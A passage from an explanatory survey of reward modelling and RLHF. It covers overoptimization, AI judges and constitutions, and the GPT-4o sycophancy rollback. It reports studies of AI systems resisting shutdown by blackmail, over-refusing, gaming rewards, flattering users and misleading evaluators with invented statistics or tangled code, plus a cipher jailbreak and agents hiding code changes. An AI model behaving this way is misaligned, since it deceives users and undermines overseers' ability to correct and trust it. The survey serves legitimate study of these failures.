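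Collecting fresh labels should help more. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the formula gives a score that is higher by b·d·ln k. In the invented case at d = 7.39, the second round adds 0.51 to the score, the third 0.30 and the fourth 0.21. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes retraining as a way to slow overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

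### What the policy exploits

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout those data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra text makes them worse. Random noise in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the training score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the score is then real, so quality still rises, though more slowly than the score.

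In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences, sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human preferences, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length. The share that remained was 27% for dialogues with machine-made preferences and 53% for technical questions ranked by upvotes.

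They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length, which is a crude measured reward. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on the dialogues, against 58% and 63% for training on the learned reward. Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on the dialogues. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

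I would be wrong to conclude from this that judging adds nothing.

These were weak reward models. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so length was most of what it had learned. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, by contrast, labellers still preferred the trained model's summaries after a correction for length.

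Fixed formulas lose accuracy in a similar way. ROUGE, which scores word overlap, agreed with the labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' imitation model. For summaries from the policies trained with human feedback, agreement was about 50%, which is chance.

### Rare, enormous errors

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that whether a KL penalty protects against this depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

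Suppose a worthless answer gets a reward that is 10,000 points too high, and the starting policy writes it once in 100 million tries. A trained policy that writes it once in 1,000 tries raises its average reward by 10. It behaves like the starting policy the other 99.9% of the time, so its KL divergence is only about 0.01 and the penalty is very small. Users see no improvement. This is possible when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. If the probability fell exponentially, to e^(−10,000) for this answer, the same increase in average reward would require a KL divergence of about 10.

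Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 ordinary model-written texts. The team also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a policy a KL divergence of about 13, and the policy would gain less than 0.03 in reward. A reward with an upper limit, such as a mark out of ten, also rules out this kind of failure.

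Kwa and colleagues also proved that, when errors are light-tailed, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues' curves clearly don't show this. The proof assumes that the error is independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice. For example, when an answer is already too long, each added sentence makes it worse while increasing the reward model's overestimate of its quality.

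### How much optimisation a set of comparisons allows

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model, in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

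σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the probability that any given answer is a candidate for a new prompt, a rough stand-in for how well the data generalise.

The limit from K exists because a policy that stays near its starting point can favour good answers only to a limited degree. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for the prompt, and the data carry no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best of those candidates, and the best of N normal draws averages at most σ·√(2 ln N) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers and choosing the highest-ranked candidate.

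The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula gives the point where gains must stop but does not predict how far quality falls afterwards.

To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, against 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger reward models with clean labels. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons,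 so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. It also covered only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the exact solution for a KL penalty. They leave human preferences and policy training to later work.

### When the reference is itself a model

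All these curves depend on a reference model that may share the errors of the reward models it checks. In Gao and colleagues' design, the reference model also produced the training labels, so any answer it wrongly scores highly counts as good. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human evaluators, so the pattern doesn't depend on the reference model, but errors in that model could still shift the measured position of the peak.

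*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model judges. When people supplied both the labels and the final evaluation, quality rose and then fell. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both, the fall disappeared, and it seemed possible to keep optimizing for much longer. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). A high rate of agreement on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that a model can detect overoptimization.

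The fall in quality returned when Dubois and colleagues used 13 different simulated labellers and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. They suspect that inconsistent labels produce worse reward models, which are easier to exploit. Noise can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues' labels had none. Another possibility is that a judge misses faults that the policy learned from that judge's own labels.

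Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found evidence for that second explanation. They evaluated the policies both with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the small ones and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. The evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization. Quality therefore probably peaks earlier than a related model indicates, and a developer who relied on such a model would train for too long.

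### Ensembles and early stopping

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to exploit several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores cautiously, using either the lowest of the five or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither method showed any overoptimization, even with a quarter of the labels wrong, and the final reference score was up to about 75% higher than with single reward models. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's quality.

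Coste and colleagues again used a model as the reference for quality and trained their reward models on its labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and were less positive about ensembles. Their ensembles worked best when the members were pretrained separately, which is expensive. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

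Even the best ensembles failed where all the members made the same mistake, because taking the lowest of five scores doesn't help when all five are too high. In one set of preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble the share was roughly 50%. Summaries also doubled in length, though policies rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to get wrong.

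Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gets about the same reference scores from one network with three output heads as from three separate reward models, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. These designs do this by sharing a pretrained network, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that share a pretrained network have errors that coincide.

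The other remedy is to stop before true reward peaks. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, where they could compute the true reward exactly. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. In their geometric explanation, an optimiser can at first move straight towards higher training reward, which also raises true reward if the two rewards are similar enough. Eventually it reaches the edge of what is possible in that world and has to move along it, and this change of direction may lower true reward.

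Karwowski and colleagues' rule stops training when a further change in behaviour brings too little extra training reward to guarantee that true reward is still rising. It prevented the fall in every experiment, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it has to allow for the worst true reward consistent with the designer's assumptions. The designer must also supply a limit on how far the training reward can differ from the true one. If that limit is too low, the policy may do as badly as it would with no stopping rule. They suggest estimating the limit from a more expensive evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

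## Written principles applied by an AI judge: Constitutional AI and its successors

Human comparisons are expensive, and even a developer who has collected a hundred thousand of them can't easily tell what behavior they reward. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this problem with an early chatbot trained on crowdworkers' comparisons. The chatbot often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could give canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. When a question was harmful, the crowdworkers had preferred evasive answers, so evasion earned a high reward. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the crowdworkers' judgments about harm with those of a language model that applied a set of short written principles, which they called a constitution.

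### One prompt through both stages

In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, without any reward. Human feedback has trained this model only to be helpful, so it helps with nearly anything. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to list the ways this answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.

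The researchers ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate both the revised answers, without the critiques, and helpful answers to ordinary questions.

The critiques were often wrong. In an exchange about shoplifting, the second critique described the revised answer as perfect, and the fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though the user had not mentioned children. Large models' revisions were almost as harmless without critiques, but Bai and colleagues kept them because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

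The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Suppose one answer to the wifi question refuses in a single line, and the other explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. Another language model, the judge, is given the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, a few worked examples and one principle, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers record the probabilities the judge assigns to A and to B as its next token. If the fuller answer gets 80%, the label for this pair is 0.8.

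The reward model then learns from these labels much as it would from human choices, except that a label p can be a fraction:

loss = −p · log sigmoid(Δ) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−Δ)

Δ is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The loss is smallest when Δ = log( p/(1 − p) ), so for a label of p = 0.8, the loss is smallest when Δ is 1.39.

Fractional labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. But when the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, the reasoning usually committed it to one option, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 between the two responses' scores, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which allows a gap of at most 0.41.

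Finally, the policy trains against the reward model. During this stage, the principles affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

Humans still labelled all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons used to train the reward model, while the AI judge labelled all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the helpful model that produced the revisions had been trained on human feedback.

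### What the constitution changed

Crowdworkers talked with the resulting 52-billion-parameter models and chose between pairs of answers. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional policy less harmful than policies trained entirely on human labels. It was also almost never evasive.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the constitutional policy. In this test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections over equally harmless ones that dodged the question. The rival policy was trained on labels from workers who had no such instruction. Some of the constitutional policy's advantage therefore probably comes from better instructions rather than a better judge. But an AI judge makes instructions much cheaper to change, since a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel the whole dataset without hiring anyone.

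Overtraining made some policies too harsh and led others to add stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to harmful prompts. One policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. One likely reason for the stock phrases is that the judge sees only one conversation at a time, so it can favor an answer for a kind sentence without seeing that the policy writes the same sentence to everyone.

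Bai and colleagues responded by rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or over-reactive answers, which seemed to help. Drawing a different principle for each comparison also made the reward model more robust. These were impressions from reading samples. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not plot how quality changed as the training score rose.

### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI changed both the labeller and the instructions, and added a stage of self-revision. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) changed only the labeller. They trained one policy on human comparisons and another on comparisons by Google's PaLM 2 Large, otherwise using the same method. The judge was given a task description, the source text and two candidate answers, and in some versions it reasoned before choosing. Because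 models often favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

People then compared the trained policies with the starting model. In summarisation, they preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between the two policies was not statistically significant in either task. On harmful prompts, raters judged 88% of answers harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

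PaLM 2 Large agreed with human labellers on 78% of the summary pairs on which the labeller had expressed high confidence. Lee and colleagues compared this with the slightly lower agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had found among people, but the restriction to high-confidence pairs tilts the comparison in the model's favour.

Their most surprising result came from a much weaker judge, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. It agreed with people on only 63% of those pairs, yet people preferred a policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. In another version, the researchers dropped the reward model and had the small judge score each answer directly from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so it could reflect slight preferences. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same network,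 and people still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time.

### Narrower questions for the judge

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves it to the judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted more control at OpenAI. They divided the company's policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, or that it criticises the user's morals. Their judge saw the prompt, the answer and one such statement, and replied yes or no. The reward was

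total reward = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

where r is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, φᵢ is in most cases the judge's probability that statement i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer to the same prompt, and adjusted w until the total reward ranked them correctly. With about 20 weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The judge's answers go straight into the reward during training, so no second reward model has to learn the rules from examples.

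Members of the research team then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Reward | Answers free of disallowed content | Acceptable requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training on human labels produced the safest model, but training on the rules did better overall because it caused far fewer needless refusals. The annotators' opinions were only part of the cause of those refusals. In a first attempt, the policy trained on human labels refused every acceptable request in the test because the data contained too few examples of low-ranked refusals. Some annotators also favoured, without being asked to, answers that gave people at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which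 doesn't help users in other countries.

The researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled answers, which they used to refine the judge's prompts. The method also required a large judge. Accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 94% for a model about the size of GPT-4, 75% for one trained with roughly 0.5% of the computing power used for that model, and 44% for the smallest. Policies trained with weak judges learned mainly to refuse requests.

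A model trained on such rewards has to infer the rules from its scores. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* introduced a method that teaches the model the rules directly. The developers put the relevant safety policy into the prompt of a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They collected responses whose reasoning referred to the policy, then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. The model thus learned to recall the policy unprompted. They then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model that had access to the safety policies.

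In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, recalls the rule against helping with crime, and refuses. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and rival companies' models, and refused fewer harmless requests. It also reported that the safety data contained no human-written answers. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much training on the reward improved the model beyond the imitation stage.

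### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

The principles Anthropic used in 2022 were each a sentence or two long. The constitution it published in January 2026 instead explains at length how Claude should behave and why, with firm rules only for a few especially dangerous cases. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens. Anthropic argues that a model that understands the reasons will cope better with situations that no rule covers.

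Anthropic now also trains Claude on the text of the principles itself. Willison recounts that in late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its own values, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used it in training. The model is unlikely to have learned to recite the document from a judge's scores. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to generate several kinds of training data: documents about the constitution, relevant conversations, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Only the rankings resemble the 2022 judge's work. Anthropic does not disclose how many rankings it uses, or whether it trains a reward model on them.

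Most of the measured effects come from fine-tuning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in invented scenarios that offer an AI agent an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant refused similar unethical options lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

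A much smaller dataset did at least as well, even though its dilemmas are faced by the user and the assistant only gives advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The rate was about 1% with this rewriting and 19% without it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

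Kutasov and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a smaller Claude model, using tasks that reward harmless behaviour. All the versions improved with this training, and those already trained on text about the constitution stayed ahead throughout. The researchers do not describe the rewards in enough detail to show whether a judge applied the constitution. They list keeping rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

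They also considered whether flawed rewards had caused the blackmail, and concluded that it was mainly caused by gaps in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. Adding descriptions of tools to these tasks, even though the tools were of no use in them, made reinforcement learning reduce misbehaviour faster.

Good results on these scenarios don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. A later case study on Anthropic's research blog acknowledges the progress on blackmail but describes agents in other simulated jobs altering records and hiding a change to code.

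### OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also drops much of the detailed guidance on style, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants models to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

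OpenAI has disclosed less about how this text enters training. Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, and that OpenAI was exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles. OpenAI therefore had no finished training run whose effect it could have measured. Deliberative alignment gave the reward model access to safety policies, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether its reward models are now given the whole Spec.

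OpenAI does use an AI judge to measure how well models follow the Spec. According to its alignment blog, GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, a conversation and criteria written for that case, then scores the answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The median is the final score. This is an evaluation, and one could not tell from a rise in the score which part of training had produced it.

The wording matters more if models are to learn from the text itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in substance. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that in many of the new examples several reasons point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

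### Whether the judge can add anything

An AI judge can draw only on its training and its prompt, which invites the objection that it can return only what its training put there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. The question is then how the difference between these probabilities affects the policy. Lee and colleagues warn that training could amplify a judge's biases.

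When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model to select good examples of an assistant under temptation, training on them worked even less well than training on examples chosen by a prompted judge. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, had a poor sense of proper behaviour in such situations. If so, the preference model could not correct this weakness in the policy it was judging.

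The objection is weaker than it looks, because a model often fails to use knowledge it gained in training. The helpful model in Bai and colleagues' experiment recommended a hacking app, then correctly explained why that was wrong. It had the knowledge to judge the answer but did not use it when writing one. Training on the judge's verdicts teaches the policy to use that knowledge in its ordinary answers. Lee and colleagues' test supports this. A single network served as both judge and starting policy, so the policy had no better-informed teacher, and people, not the judge, confirmed that it improved.

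The judge can also know about harm without an earlier round of safety training. In the basic version of Constitutional AI, the judge was a pretrained model that had learned about privacy and theft from human writing. The prompt adds information that pretraining could not provide. For example, Mu and colleagues' rules specified that OpenAI wants a short apology without a lecture.

None of this helps where the judge can't recognise the fault, however well the principle is worded. Bai and colleagues were hopeful about AI supervision only if the supervisor became more capable along with the model it supervises and continued to share its developers' aims. People were able to check the results in these experiments because a rude refusal or a hacking tip is easy to spot. Lee and colleagues still recommend carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment.

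## User approval as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users' ratings are free and arrive in huge numbers. Unlike paid labellers, whom a developer can instruct, retrain or dismiss, users rate without instructions, and they rate answers about their own work, plans and opinions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways, for example by praising bad work or agreeing with a mistake.

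### Release and rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

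OpenAI trains its updates with several rewards at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each reward shapes the resulting model. Teams test many small changes separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate update.

The April candidate combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and said each change may have contributed. OpenAI has not published how it weighted the reward signals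 or described the primary one, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

Other accounts put more of the blame on user ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from earlier the same week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. It also reports that the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

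### How a second reward can reverse a ranking

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan in which the rent exceeds the likely sales. A frank answer points this out, and a flattering one calls the plan bold. In this invented example, the primary reward scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A reward that predicts users' approval scores them 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

| Rewards and weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
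|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary 80%, user approval 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Primary 60%, user approval 20%, another reward with the same leaning 20% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The primary reward is still higher for the frank answer in every row. Either added reward would pass a test on its own, because the frank answer still has the higher total. With both added, the flattering answer scores higher by only 0.06, but GRPO would magnify that difference. OpenAI hasn't said that its changes interacted in this way, and memory and fresh data aren't rewards, but the example shows how changes that look harmless individually can do harm together.

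### Why the tests passed

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on fixed sets of prompts, checks it for safety, has experts talk to it and tries it on a small number of users. The April update's results on the fixed tests generally looked good. But none of the fixed tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and researchers at the company were already studying related problems.

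The trial on users was an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people and compares the results. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers from a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The test was unlikely to expose the problem, because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. If people tend to like flattery, it inflates both the training score and the score used to check it.

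According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and staff created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive metrics over these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

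### The same trade-off at Meta

Meta published an experiment that varies only the weight on user approval, which OpenAI's account lacks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used as their measure of approval the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

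The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of zero, and its helpfulness score was 4% lower. At 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they were no longer. The models also learned to say goodbye, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart in the training data. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of answers with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

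HH had the opposite fault of prolonging conversations, so rewards from users don't always produce the same bad habit. The habit depends on which click the developer counts and when people tend to make it. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained to earn hearts, the heart predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

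### Whether people prefer agreement

Researchers had studied the underlying preference before the incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes dropped a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it.

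To find out whether human ratings encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or matched the user's views better. A statistical model used these features to predict the workers' choices with 71% accuracy. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

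Sharma and colleagues next wrote persuasive answers that agreed with 266 common misconceptions, and scored them with the preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) used to train Claude 2. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable judges as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so a user who does may well do worse.

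More optimisation did not always increase sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with this preference model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased two. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have been its only source. The preference model selected more truthful answers when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthfulness. It evidently contained some information about the truth that did not affect its scores by default.

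Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs. Under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty of weight β, agreement rises if the average of exp(r/β), where r is the reward, is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its corrections. With light optimisation, this reduces to comparing the two average rewards. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction and β is 1, a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training agrees 40% of the time afterwards. A model that started at 0.1% reaches only 0.3%, so one that almost always corrected the claim before training is largely protected.

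With heavier optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the effect of corrections scoring better on average. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on many prompts in their experiments. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level.

### Whether training teaches models to mislead evaluators

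A sycophantic model tells people what they already believe. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval also makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. They used programming problems and questions about long stories, all with known answers. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

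For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such stories and another on general chatbot preferences. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This is a measured reward, but the researchers designed it to imitate human checking, since the students mostly wrote simple tests of their own. The right-hand column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

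| Training reward | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of story arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' tests but failed harder ones. The evaluators did put in effort, using the full three minutes on questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

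These results look weaker after a later check of the code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the story. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can't check its answers, so the policy can only learn to sound right. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

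They reran only the version with general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the human study. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut off, which is a less severe fault. Nobody has rerun that experiment with the fault corrected. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did accept more wrong answers, but the study is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It shows what may happen when the judge lacks the information to check an answer. This is common in practice, since users who ask for medical advice, for example, usually can't check it.

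### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. The model talked with users simulated by language models, received thumbs up or down, and learned from these labels through repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation.

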